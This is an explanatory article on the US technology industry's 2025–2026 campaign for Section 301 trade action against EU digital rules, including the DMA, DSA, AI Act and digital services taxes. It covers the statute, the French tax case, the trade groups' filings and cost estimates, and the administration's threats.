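# The US technology lobby's campaign for Section 301 trade action against EU and other foreign digital and AI rules

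## What is Section 301, and why would it apply to foreign technology rules?

In 2025, American technology and business associations asked the US government to treat foreign digital laws as unfair trade practices. Their complaints covered the European Union's rules for online platforms and artificial intelligence, and several countries' taxes on large internet companies. The campaign centres on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States investigate foreign practices that burden its commerce and retaliate against them, usually with tariffs. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which Jamieson Greer has headed since February 2025, runs Section 301 cases.

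A trade association can complain to USTR about a foreign law, or go further and ask for a Section 301 case. Only USTR can open a case, and it must announce the decision in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. News reports often confuse complaints, requests and open cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), a primer for members of Congress, lists six cases that USTR opened between January 2025 and October 2026, none of which concerns the EU's digital rules.

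### The legal tests

The United States Code's *Enforcement of United States Rights Under Trade Agreements* (2024) requires USTR to respond to some foreign practices and allows it to respond to others.

USTR must respond when a foreign country breaks a trade agreement with the United States, or when a foreign practice burdens or restricts US commerce and is "unjustifiable", meaning contrary to the international legal rights of the United States. It is exempt from this duty in some cases, such as when the World Trade Organization (WTO) has ruled against the American claim or when retaliation would seriously harm US national security. The retaliation must affect trade equal in value to the burden that the foreign practice imposes.

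USTR may respond when a practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens or restricts US commerce. A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any international obligation, so long as it is "otherwise unfair and inequitable". Discriminatory practices include those that deny American goods, services or investment "national treatment" (treatment as good as a country gives its own) or "most-favoured-nation treatment" (treatment as good as it gives those of any other foreign country). The statute does not require retaliation in these discretionary cases to equal the burden on US commerce.

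Section 301's discretionary test can cover foreign technology rules. A company that objected to an EU platform law would only have to show that the law was unfair or discriminatory and that it burdened American commerce, not that the EU had broken a WTO rule. Since 1984 the definition of "commerce" has covered services, including transfers of information, whether or not they relate to physical goods. It also covers American investment abroad with implications for trade. An online advertising business run from California for customers in Germany falls within the definition.

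The burden on US commerce need not be large. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours a case against the EU if talks fail, points out in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* that other US trade laws require proof of "serious" or "material" injury, while Section 301 does not. One provision could make a case harder to make, because USTR must take into account, where appropriate, the opportunities that foreign firms enjoy in the United States when it judges whether a practice is unreasonable.

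### How a case runs

Any interested person, including companies and their associations, may petition USTR for action. USTR then has 45 days to decide whether to investigate, and it must publish its reasons if it declines. USTR can also start a case on its own initiative after consulting its advisory committees.

On the day it opens a case, USTR must ask the foreign government for consultations. It also invites written comments and holds a public hearing if any interested party requests one. In urgent cases, it may postpone the comments and hearing until after its decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the interagency Section 301 Committee conducts the hearings and recommends what to do. If the dispute involves a trade agreement and the talks fail, USTR must take the matter to that agreement's dispute procedure.

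USTR then determines whether the practice meets the legal tests and, if it does, what action to take. It generally has 12 months from the opening of the case, but if a trade agreement is involved, the limit is 18 months or 30 days after the dispute procedure ends, whichever comes first. USTR should act within 30 days of the determination, but it may delay action for up to 180 days if it sees substantial progress or thinks a delay would help to reach a solution. The action lapses after four years unless the petitioner or an industry that benefits from it asks in writing for it to continue.

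The 12 months are a maximum, and USTR can move much faster. In March 2026 it opened a case against 60 economies over imports made with forced labour and concluded it in June.

Under Section 301, USTR may impose tariffs or other import restrictions on a country's goods, but it must give preference to tariffs. It may charge fees on the country's services or restrict them, and it may limit or refuse the federal licences that foreign service suppliers need in some sectors. It may suspend US concessions under a trade agreement. It may also sign a binding agreement in which the foreign government drops the practice or compensates the United States with other trade benefits.

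The United States Code allows these measures against any goods or economic sector, whether or not they were involved in the disputed practice. A dispute about internet platforms can therefore lead to a tariff on handbags, as one nearly did in 2020.

### The French digital services tax

A digital services tax (DST) is a national tax on the revenue, not the profit, of large digital companies. In March 2019, France proposed a 3% DST on revenue from certain online advertising and from "digital interfaces" such as marketplaces. It applied only to companies whose revenue from those services was at least €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France, and it was retroactive to 1 January 2019.

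USTR opened a case on its own initiative on 10 July 2019, the day before the French Senate was due to take up the tax bill. Some accounts date the case from 16 July, when the Federal Register published USTR's notice, *Initiation of a Section 301 Investigation of France's Digital Services Tax* (2019). The notice listed three concerns: the revenue thresholds seemed to catch mainly American companies, the tax was retroactive, and it departed from usual tax practice, notably by taxing revenue instead of income.

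Ten witnesses spoke at a hearing in August, and French and American officials held consultations on 14 November. On 2 December USTR (2019) announced its conclusion that the tax discriminated against American companies, conflicted with prevailing principles of international tax policy and was unusually burdensome. The formal determination followed on 6 December.

Along with its findings, USTR proposed duties of up to 100% on a list of French products. *USTR proposes additional duties in response to French DST* (2019), by the accounting firm EY, valued the targeted trade at about $2.4 billion and listed cheese, Champagne, cosmetics, handbags and cast-iron cookware among the goods. USTR also asked for comments on fees or restrictions on French services. The proposal drew 37 witnesses to a two-day hearing in January 2020 and nearly 3,800 written comments, compared with 36 written submissions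 when the case opened.

On 10 July 2020, the last day the statute allowed, USTR's *Notice of Action in the Section 301 Investigation* (2020) announced a smaller measure, a 25% duty on French goods worth about $1.3 billion a year. USTR kept handbags, cosmetics and soaps on the list and removed Champagne, cheese and tableware, according to BDO's *U.S. Imposes 25% Tariffs on $1.3 Billion of French Goods* (2020).

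In the notice, USTR expected France to tax about $15 billion of American companies' revenue in 2020, which at 3% comes to $450 million. A 25% duty on $1.3 billion of goods would bring in about $325 million if imports held steady, and USTR called the amounts "comparable, though somewhat lower". The December proposal would have put up to $2.4 billion of duty on $2.4 billion of trade, more than five times the tax. Because the case was discretionary, the statute did not require the duty to roughly match the tax, but USTR chose to do so. The duty would have affected different companies from the tax. American importers would have paid it, and French makers of handbags and soap would have risked losing sales.

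Nobody paid the duties, because USTR suspended them for 180 days when it announced them, to leave time for talks. When that period ended, USTR suspended them again because it wanted a coordinated response to similar taxes in ten other jurisdictions, which it was also investigating, according to its *Suspension of Tariff Action in France Digital Services Tax Investigation* (2021). It ended the French action on 18 November 2021, according to the dated list of documents in its *Section 301* pages on digital taxes.

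The suspensions allowed time to negotiate an international framework that would have replaced national digital taxes with a common way of taxing multinationals. The framework later stalled, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the United States withdrew from it in 2025, when the French tax was still in force. The case shows that USTR will use Section 301 against a European digital measure and that a threatened tariff can accompany serious talks. It is weaker evidence that the threat makes a government repeal its law.

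USTR has already investigated the EU as a whole once. *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations of Digital Services Taxes* (2020) listed the EU among ten jurisdictions because the European Commission, the EU's executive, was considering an EU-wide tax to help pay for recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic. USTR closed that case in March 2021 without imposing tariffs.

### The foreign laws in dispute

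France's tax is similar to those of several other countries. When USTR opened the 2020 cases, Austria taxed online advertising revenue at 5%, Italy taxed digital revenue at 3% and Turkey at 7.5%, while Britain was about to adopt a rate of 2%. All four taxes applied only to companies above a high threshold of worldwide revenue. Companies object mainly to these taxes themselves rather than to the penalties for not paying.

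The other laws in the dispute regulate conduct, and their main sanction is a fine calculated on a company's worldwide turnover.

The **Digital Markets Act (DMA)** is the EU law that sets conduct rules for "gatekeepers", the online platform companies that the European Commission has designated as large enough to be covered. Among other things, gatekeepers must let rival services work with their own and let users take their data elsewhere, and they may not favour their own products over competitors'. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Digital Markets Act*.

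The **Digital Services Act (DSA)** governs how online services handle illegal content and other risks to users. It applies to almost every service that hosts or transmits users' content in the EU, from internet providers to social networks. Hosting services must let people report illegal content and must explain decisions to remove posts. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties, including assessing and reducing the wider risks their services create. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

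The **AI Act** regulates AI according to risk. It applies to companies that supply AI systems or models in the EU, wherever they are based, and to many organisations that use them. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models have further safety duties. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For developers of general-purpose models, the limit is €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher.

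For a company with $100 billion in worldwide revenue, the maximum fine for a first breach would be $10 billion under the DMA, $7 billion under the AI Act and $6 billion under the DSA. Actual fines can be far lower.

### Consultations that open no case

USTR regularly asks the public about foreign trade barriers, and the associations presented much of their argument in three of these consultations. A comment can mention Section 301 or even request a case, but it does not have the legal effect of a petition.

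The National Trade Estimate (NTE) is the list of significant foreign trade barriers that USTR must publish each year by law. A listing carries no penalty, but American negotiators use the NTE as an inventory of issues to raise with other governments. In its *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025), for the 2026 edition, USTR asked about 14 kinds of barrier, including burdensome limits on cross-border data flows and discriminatory treatment of digital products. It also asked commenters to estimate how much American exports or investment would grow if each barrier were removed.

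Special 301 is an annual review, separate from Section 301, of how other countries protect intellectual property. USTR places countries that cause concern on a Watch List or, for more serious problems, a Priority Watch List. Neither listing automatically leads to a Section 301 case. USTR must open a case within 30 days of naming a country a "Priority Foreign Country", the most serious category, unless one is already under way on the same matter or USTR decides that a case would harm US economic interests (Federal Register, 2025). In the 2026 review, USTR added the European Union to the Watch List, which calls for bilateral attention, and named Vietnam a Priority Foreign Country (USTR, 2026). It opened a Section 301 case against Vietnam in May.

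The remaining consultation was a one-off. Acting on two memoranda from President Trump, USTR opened docket USTR-2025-0001 to collect complaints about unfair trade practices and "non-reciprocal" trade arrangements. USTR's *Request for Comments To Assist in Reviewing and Identifying Unfair Trade Practices* (2025) defined unfair practices broadly, named the EU among the economies of particular interest and asked commenters to state the harm in dollars where possible. The notice appeared on 25 February 2025, and comments were due by 11 March, to feed a report to the president due by 1 April. Section 301 was one of several legal powers that the notice listed for a possible response; another was the emergency powers statute that Trump used for sweeping tariffs later that year. An association that named the DMA in this docket might therefore have been asking for a Section 301 case, some other tariff,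 or simply pressure in negotiations.

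## What did the trade groups file in 2025, and what did they ask for?

The associations mostly asked for negotiations. They complained about European digital laws, including the AI Act, throughout 2025, but none of their joint letters asked for a Section 301 case. The closest request came in November, when one association asked USTR to threaten European governments with reviving old cases about digital services taxes, not platform or AI rules.

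The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote or signed most of the filings. Its members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, and CCIA (2025) reports that its members employ more than 1.6 million people in total. Its usual partners have broader memberships. The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every kind, and the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC) represents companies that trade and invest abroad. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) reports more than 1,200 member companies, 80% of them start-ups or small and medium-sized firms.

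### March: agreements before tariffs

On 3 March, shortly after Greer took office, 36 associations sent him the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter Digital Trade USTR Greer* (2025). They included CCIA and two other prominent technology groups, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and NetChoice, alongside insurers, retailers, drug makers and film studios. They asked for trade rules that would keep data moving across borders, protect source code from forced disclosure and stop discrimination against American digital products. They opposed digital services taxes in general but named no EU law. On AI, they objected to standards and procurement rules that favour local competitors, and wanted governments to use international standards. They asked for these principles to be written into trade agreements and enforced, as the first Trump administration had done with Japan, Mexico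 and Canada. NetChoice described the letter more combatively, as a call to stop foreign governments from imposing burdensome regulations on American businesses.

Eight days later, CCIA, the Chamber and NFTC filed comments in USTR's one-off docket on unfair and non-reciprocal trade. That review was likely to lead to tariffs, but all three groups encouraged USTR to pursue talks.

CCIA (2025) asked for "engagement and negotiations" over digital barriers in key markets and attached a factsheet on the cost of EU rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce devoted much of its filing, *Chamber Comments on Foreign Trade Barriers USTR* (2025), to the case against tariffs. It argued that American importers pay the duties and that more than half of US imports are materials and parts for American manufacturers. It also feared that foreign governments would retaliate against US services exports, which exceeded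 $1 trillion in 2024. The Chamber supplied long annexes on foreign barriers but told USTR that they were not meant to justify broad tariffs. It did accept "more targeted approaches where necessary", which leaves room for a Section 301 duty on a short list of goods.

NFTC took a similar position in its *Written Submission of the National Foreign Trade Council* (2025). It wrote that tariffs work better "as a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" and that negotiation is "always the preferred option". It criticised digital services taxes and the EU's "digital sovereignty agenda", a loose name for efforts to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It mentioned Section 301 as a remedy only to point out that the statute provides for negotiated solutions.

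On 12 March, fourteen associations addressed a separate letter on foreign AI rules to President Trump, whose administration was preparing its AI Action Plan. The signatories included CCIA, the Chamber, CTA and the National Association of Manufacturers (NFTC, 2025). They called the EU's AI rules "highly prescriptive and overarching" and feared that other countries would copy them. They also criticised Brazil's proposed AI regulation, forced disclosure of source code and algorithms, and foreign attempts to block American investments in American AI developers.

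The signers mainly complained that governments regulate harmless uses of AI too heavily. They called the foreign frameworks "non-risk-based", which describes the AI Act poorly, since that law sets its duties by risk. It would be fairer to argue that the EU classifies too many uses as high-risk or asks too much of the companies involved, but the letter contains no examples of either.

They asked Trump to use "available diplomatic and economic tools" to deter such laws and to include AI in future trade agreements. Economic tools could include tariffs, but the signers did not mention tariffs or Section 301. Most of their specific requests were about diplomacy and technical standards.

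ITI did not sign the AI letter, but two weeks later it joined seven other groups, including CTA and NFTC, in another letter to Greer, CTA's *United States Global Technology Leadership* (2025). They asked for new and upgraded trade agreements and warned that tariffs on technology inputs would harm the businesses Trump wanted to help. They mentioned Section 301 in a footnote about the case against China in Trump's first term, when USTR delayed and finally suspended duties on a list of goods that included many of their members' products. Section 301 tariffs can hurt the industry that asks for them because many technology companies import hardware.

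At about the same time, USTR published its 2025 National Trade Estimate. The Biden administration had dropped many digital rules from the 2024 edition, and NetChoice welcomed the new one because it criticised both the DMA and the AI Act. CCIA hoped it would be a "blueprint" for enforcement and future agreements.

### The July letter and its aftermath

In early July, US and EU officials were negotiating the deal that became the Turnberry agreement, and the associations feared that it would leave European digital rules unchanged. On 2 July, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, urged the administration to put the DMA and DSA on the agenda. Its *Letter to the Trump Administration Regarding Non-Tariff Attacks on US Tech Firms* (2025) drew on a database of more than 100 foreign policies that ITIF considered unfair to leading American technology companies.

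Nine associations wrote to Trump the next day. The signers of the letter, which NFTC (2025) also published, were:

- ACT | The App Association
- CCIA
- the Coalition of Services Industries
- CTA
- NFTC
- the Software & Information Industry Association
- TechNet
- the Technology Trade Regulation Alliance
- the US Chamber of Commerce

The nine groups named the DMA, the DSA, digital services taxes, the AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (its main privacy law) and a cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services. They called these measures discriminatory, unreasonable and burdensome, terms close to those in Section 301's discretionary test. But they asked for "an explicit commitment" from the EU, in the trade deal, to address the most harmful parts of its rules, rather than for Section 301 action.

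The associations' list of harmful provisions included discriminatory thresholds, arbitrary compliance demands, abusive fines and the extension of rules to further services. Most of these points fit the DMA better than the AI Act, and the associations made no separate demand about the AI Act's existing provisions. They wanted the EU to promise that future laws, including those on AI and cloud computing, would not single out American companies. They cited as a model Canada, which had just withdrawn its digital services tax as a condition of continued trade talks with the United States. They warned that a deal that ignored the issue would give the EU and other governments "tacit approval" to continue.

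Neither ITI nor NetChoice signed the letter, and their documented positions on the EU in 2025 are less specific. ITI's senior vice president put its membership at 80 companies involved in American AI (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). The group supported the general requests for trade agreements in March. NetChoice supported the 3 March letter and praised the NTE's treatment of the DMA and AI Act. It also backed the Section 301 case on Brazil, citing Brazil's AI rules, but USTR had already opened that case, and it did not concern the EU.

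CCIA used stronger language than before in a statement for a House Judiciary Committee hearing on 3 September, asking Congress and the administration to consider "all available tools and remedies" if Europe continued to discriminate against American companies. That phrase could cover Section 301, though CCIA did not name the statute. CCIA criticised the DMA, the DSA and two British laws, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act and the Online Safety Act. It also complained that the British competition regulator had singled out AI services for possible conduct rules without saying what those rules would require.

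### The October lists and the case against them

On 30 October, CCIA, NFTC and CTA filed comments for the 2026 NTE. The immediate request in such a filing is a listing.

CCIA (2025) listed 516 barriers to digital trade in 61 countries in its submission. Its categories included DMA-style platform rules, digital services taxes, requirements to store data locally and barriers to the development of AI. The total reflects how broadly CCIA defines a barrier more than how much harm the measures do, because a minor measure counts as much as a major law. Jonathan McHale, CCIA's vice president for digital trade, also praised the administration for the removal of enacted or proposed digital taxes in Canada, India, Pakistan and New Zealand.

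NFTC's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025) raised AI and copyright as an issue across countries. Developers train AI models on huge collections of text, images and other material, much of it under copyright. NFTC argued that limits on this use, or impractical licensing requirements, would be trade barriers. It singled out Brazil's proposals and was also concerned about debates in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, which it thought could affect models developed in the United States.

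In its comments, CTA asked USTR to list the barriers and to "take a strong stand" against them in trade negotiations. Its categories of barriers included AI measures. The comments later became an exhibit in Section 301 papers concerning Coupang, an online retailer that operates mainly in South Korea.

The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the whole exercise. In Public Citizen's *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025), filed on 29 October, it called the NTE a "corporate hit list" of other countries' public-interest laws. It asked USTR to leave out the AI Act, the DMA, the DSA and foreign privacy laws, and to confine the report to actual trade policies such as tariffs, quotas and import licences. It argued that:

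- governments have a right to protect privacy, competition and safety, which USTR had acknowledged in the 2024 edition when it dropped the DMA and several other digital laws;
- American companies could use the listings against similar laws at home, where a majority of Americans favour more regulation of technology companies;
- threats against foreign digital laws could drive other countries to look for alternatives to American technology.

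Public Citizen's disagreement with industry is partly about which domestic laws USTR should list in the NTE. It supported the NTE's newer categories for poor labour and environmental protection, and criticised a Kenyan law that it said would shield American technology companies from lawsuits by Kenyan workers.

In March, the Chamber argued that many of the barriers USTR dropped from its National Trade Estimate (NTE) report in 2024 broke commitments in trade agreements, and that USTR had a duty to enforce those commitments. CTA pointed to the law behind the report, which requires USTR to identify barriers to American electronic commerce. McHale defended CCIA's list by arguing that the barriers hurt exports in a sector where the United States runs a large surplus.

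The Chamber's argument is stronger for countries such as Canada, whose trade agreement with the United States includes detailed digital rules, than for the EU, which has no such agreement. CTA's argument supports listing a law that burdens trade, whatever its purpose, but it does not show that the law is unfair. Public Citizen's main concern is that readers will take a listing to mean that it is. Both sides agree that laws which treat foreign companies worse are a problem, but they disagree about whether the European laws do so.

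### November: a threat to revive the digital tax cases

CCIA made its most detailed requests in November, three months after the United States and the EU set out their trade deal in a joint statement. In *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025), CCIA counted 67 barriers that the EU and its members had enacted or proposed in recent years, and complained that many had appeared since the statement.

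On the DMA, CCIA wanted the European Commission to reconsider the law's thresholds, finish its long-running investigations and open no new ones until it had completed a review due by May 2026. CCIA also wanted a commitment not to extend gatekeeper-style designations to AI or other sectors. It asked USTR to oppose rules that would favour European cloud providers in public contracts, and network fees, which would make online services pay telecom companies for carrying their traffic. It made no request about the AI Act itself.

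CCIA invoked Section 301 only over digital services taxes. It asked USTR to "put the EU on notice" that the agency would revive suspended Section 301 proceedings unless European governments withdrew their existing taxes.

Digital services taxes were an easier target than the regulations, because USTR had already investigated the Austrian, French, Italian and Spanish taxes and found them discriminatory. Those four taxes raised $1.5 billion in 2023, mostly from American companies. CCIA was also worried about new and higher taxes, since Poland was considering a tax of 3–7.5% and the French National Assembly had voted on 28 October to double France's rate to 6%. CTA's October filing mentions a French rate of 15%, the figure in an amendment adopted six days before that vote.

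"Suspended" may be the wrong word for the old proceedings. USTR ended the French action in 2021, so it might need a new investigation before imposing duties.

AI rules became prominent again in January 2026, when CCIA filed comments for Special 301, the intellectual property review. CCIA (2026) added a section on restrictive AI regulations and licensing mandates in Brazil, India and the EU. It asked USTR to identify and discourage discriminatory practices that governments present as intellectual property policy, but did not recommend any country for a watch list.

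### CCIA's cost estimates

Many of the campaign's cost figures come from a factsheet that CCIA attached to its March comments. According to CCIA's *EU Digital Regulations are Costing U.S. Tech Firms Billions Annually* (2025), complying with EU digital rules costs a large American company an average of $430 million a year, or about $2.2 billion in total for the five largest. CCIA put each company's potential exposure to litigation, fines and penalties at $4.3–12.5 billion a year. CCIA's *Costs to U.S. Companies from EU Digital Regulation* adds lost revenue across the five companies of $14.8 billion from online advertising and $18.1 billion from platforms, subscriptions and cloud services.

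In July, CCIA combined these figures into a headline total of up to $97.6 billion a year. CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025) breaks it down as follows:

| Component | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Compliance | $2.2 billion |
| Fines and penalties | up to $62.5 billion |
| Lost revenue | $32.9 billion |
| Total | up to $97.6 billion |

Almost two-thirds of the total is fines and penalties that companies might have to pay. These would reach $62.5 billion only if all five companies incurred the maximum of $12.5 billion in the same year. Without them, the total falls to about $35 billion, nearly all of it sales that CCIA believes the companies would have made under lighter rules.

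CCIA also gave a "conservative" total of $38.9 billion. If its estimates for compliance and lost revenue stay the same, that leaves $3.8 billion for fines across all five companies, which is less than the $4.3 billion CCIA gave as the minimum exposure for one company alone. The two estimates must use different assumptions about fines.

CCIA's $2.2 billion compliance figure is smaller and easier to believe, but little of it can come from AI rules. CCIA attributed roughly $1 billion to the DMA and $750 million to the DSA, which leaves about a fifth for all other EU digital laws, including the AI Act if CCIA counted it.

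CCIA gave the largest estimate in its November paper, saying that EU digital regulation could cost American firms up to $2.2 trillion in total by 2030. Compliance costs and fines cannot add up to that much. Five companies that each incurred the maximum exposure for five years would lose about $0.3 trillion, and even the full $97.6 billion a year from 2025 to 2030 comes to less than $0.6 trillion.

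Most of the $2.2 trillion seems to be a forecast of lost sales. In RealClearMarkets' *Transatlantic Cooperation and the E.U.'s Digital War on U.S. Tech* (2025), Carl Schramm, a Syracuse University professor who described the $97.6 billion estimate as his own research, explained the $2.2 trillion as the cumulative revenue that American technology companies might lose by 2030. The Washington Examiner's *Experts urge Trump administration to take tough stance against EU regulations* also gives $2.2 trillion as lost revenue from digital services, and adds a further $325 billion in lost research and development.

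The forecast loss of $2.2 trillion from 2025 to 2030 averages about $367 billion a year. That is eleven times the revenue loss that CCIA estimated for 2024, and far more than the $200 billion of digitally enabled services that the United States exported to the euro area in 2024. The forecast could still be right, because export figures leave out American companies' sales through European subsidiaries, but only if losses grow extremely fast. The cost to the companies would also be less than the lost revenue, because they would have had to spend money to earn it.

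## What has the Trump administration threatened, and what has it done?

President Trump threatened a Section 301 case over the EU's treatment of American technology companies in September 2025 and announced one in July 2026, but USTR does not appear to have opened it. The Section 301 cases that cover the EU concern forced labour and manufacturing overcapacity. The administration has mostly pressed its complaints about digital rules in talks with the EU, refusing to lower its steel tariffs until the EU gives way.

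The administration criticised the AI Act in the 2025 NTE, but its threats have been about platform rules, fines and taxes. These are the main steps it took on digital rules:

| Date | Step | Type | Digital issues named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Trump's memorandum to USTR and other agencies | Formal instruction | Digital taxes, fines, platform rules |
| 31 March 2025 | 2025 NTE | Formal report | DMA, AI Act and others |
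| 15 July 2025 | Case against Brazil | Formal Section 301 case | Digital trade, electronic payments |
| 21 August 2025 | US–EU joint statement | Negotiation | Network fees, "unjustified" barriers |
| 25 August 2025 | Trump's threat of tariffs and chip limits | Statement | Digital taxes, platform laws |
| 5 September 2025 | Trump's threat of a case against the EU | Statement | Fines on Google and Apple |
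| 24 November 2025 | Offer on steel tariffs | Negotiation | DMA and similar rules |
| 16 December 2025 | USTR's post naming European companies | Statement | Taxes, fines, platform rules |
| April 2026 | Greer's remarks on talks with the EU | Negotiation | DMA, digital taxes |
| June 2026 | Trump's threats of 100% tariffs | Statement | Digital taxes |
| 15 July 2026 | Tariffs on Brazil | Formal Section 301 action | Same case as above |
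| 23 July 2026 | Greer's statement on Google | Statement | DMA, fines |
| 24 July 2026 | Trump's announcement of a case against the EU | Statement | Fines |
| October 2026 | Renewed condition for steel relief | Negotiation | DMA enforcement |

### 2025: a trade deal and an offer on steel

In his February memorandum, Trump told USTR to decide whether to renew its Section 301 cases on the digital services taxes of Austria, Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Turkey. He also ordered a review of whether European and British rules led American companies to restrict speech online. CCIA, the Chamber and NFTC commented that March in a consultation based partly on the memorandum. USTR did not revive the tax cases. In May 2026, the most recent digital tax cases on its official list, *Section 301 Investigations*, were still from 2020.

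The Turnberry agreement gave the associations part of what they wanted. USTR's *Ambassador Jamieson Greer Issues Statement on U.S.-EU Deal* (2025), released when the two sides settled the outline in July 2025, stressed access to the European market, $750 billion of energy purchases and $600 billion of investment. In the joint statement of 21 August, the two sides added a promise to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network fees, and both sides agreed not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions.

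The nine associations that wrote to Trump in July had asked for an explicit commitment on the parts of the EU's rules they considered most harmful. The joint statement is that specific only about network fees. It does not define "unjustified" or name the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act, so each side could interpret the promise as it liked. On AI, the statement mainly records the EU's intention to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

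Four days later, Trump threatened "substantial tariffs and export restrictions on chips" against countries that hinder American digital companies (Fortune, 2025). The EU had just said it would buy the chips he was threatening to withhold. His complaint was about digital taxes and platform laws, not AI rules.

Trump first threatened the EU with a Section 301 case over its digital policies on 5 September (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). Earlier that day, the European Commission had fined Google $3.5 billion under the EU's general antitrust rules, not the DMA, so even a successful American case against the DMA would not have removed the fine's legal basis. USTR did not open a case.

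The administration tried a different approach on 24 November, when Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made their first official visit to Brussels since the deal. Lutnick offered "a cool steel and aluminum deal" if the EU rolled back its technology rules, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). *Greer, Lutnick optimistic EU will address digital issues* (Fortnam, 2025) made clear that the EU would have to act first. The American side complained that DMA-style thresholds often apply almost exclusively to American companies and called enforcement "quite aggressive", Eunews (2025) reported.

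The steel and aluminium tariffs, then 50%, are based on a separate national security law, so the administration could use them as leverage without opening a Section 301 case, holding a hearing or proving that the DMA was unfair. According to the law firm Steptoe, the EU sees linking the tariffs to its digital rules as a breach of the Turnberry truce, and Washington's main concerns are the DMA and the DSA.

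On 16 December USTR threatened European companies by name in a social media post. It accused the EU and some member states of discriminatory lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives, and said that if these continued it would start "using every tool at its disposal", according to the text in MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025). Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists DHL, SAP, Amadeus, Capgemini, Publicis and Mistral AI among the companies USTR named as enjoying free access to the American market. Bloomberg's *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax* adds Accenture, Siemens and Spotify.

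USTR pointed out that American law allows fees or restrictions on foreign services. It had chosen duties on goods in the French tax case, but fees on services could apply to software companies and consultancies. Mistral, a French developer of AI models, was listed as a possible target for retaliation, not because of any complaint about AI rules.

USTR also warned that it would take a similar approach to other countries that followed an "EU-style strategy". Fortune reported that CCIA and NetChoice also worried that the EU had given other countries a "blueprint" for targeting American businesses. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the administration was preparing a Section 301 investigation, the second sign in four months that a case might be coming.

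### 2026: talks, then an announced investigation

USTR published its 2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) on 31 March, five months after CCIA, NFTC and CTA filed their lists of trade barriers. The report could only list the barriers, so CTA's request for a strong stand in negotiations depended on Greer's talks with the EU.

Those talks were under way by April, when Greer said the United States was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever" (quoted by ITIF). At a House hearing on 22 April, he said he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from the EU, South Korea and Australia, The Korea Times (2026) reported. He also expected to use Section 301 on digital issues if needed and planned to discuss digital services taxes with Europe that week, according to Newsquawk's *USTR Greer says they expect to use section 301 on digital issues* (2026).

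The Korea Times noted that USTR was already conducting Section 301 investigations into these countries. Those investigations concerned forced labour and, for the EU and South Korea, overcapacity as well, though a reader could easily mistake them for investigations into digital rules.

In June, shortly before a G7 summit, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all French Champagne and wine over France's digital services tax, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026). That month he also threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. CCIA had asked for pressure over these taxes the previous November.

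The European Parliament approved the Turnberry deal that month by 440 votes to 151. Stan (2026) pointed out in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that the vote did not settle whether the DMA and DSA would survive American pressure.

In July the Commission was about to fine Google again, this time under the DMA. On 21 July Reuters reported that 25 Republican lawmakers, including Adrian Smith, chair of the House trade subcommittee, had written to Trump. They argued that the DMA was likely to cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses and to burden them in ways that European and Chinese rivals would escape. They also asked why the Commission had designated Apple, Meta and Amazon as gatekeepers but not the Chinese retailers Temu and AliExpress.

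The lawmakers' letter, as quoted by Foo (2026) in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, asked the United States to use "all available tools", including Section 301, "if a dialogue does not deliver quickly". This went further than the associations' joint letters of 2025 but still put talks first. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, described the letter less conditionally, as a call for a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and DSA.

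The Commission fined Google €890 million on 23 July. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer criticised the fine and two other recent DMA measures on Google's Android operating system and search service. He called those measures "de facto forced technology transfer" and calculated that the EU's fines on Google add up to more than 2% of the EU's budget. He wanted dialogue, but only "during a ceasefire". He did not threaten a Section 301 case or mention the AI Act.

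The next day, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United States would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation" into the "robbing" of American companies. Hallam (2026), in *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*, reported that he listed penalties against several technology companies and predicted that they would be "entirely" reversed. Section 301 gives USTR no power to reverse the fines, which only the Commission or the EU's courts could cancel.

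News outlets and advocates treated the announcement of an investigation as the start of one. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reported that the administration "is launching" an investigation. ITIF's statement that day (2026) said both that the administration "plans to initiate" a case and that it "is initiating" one.

### Did USTR open the case?

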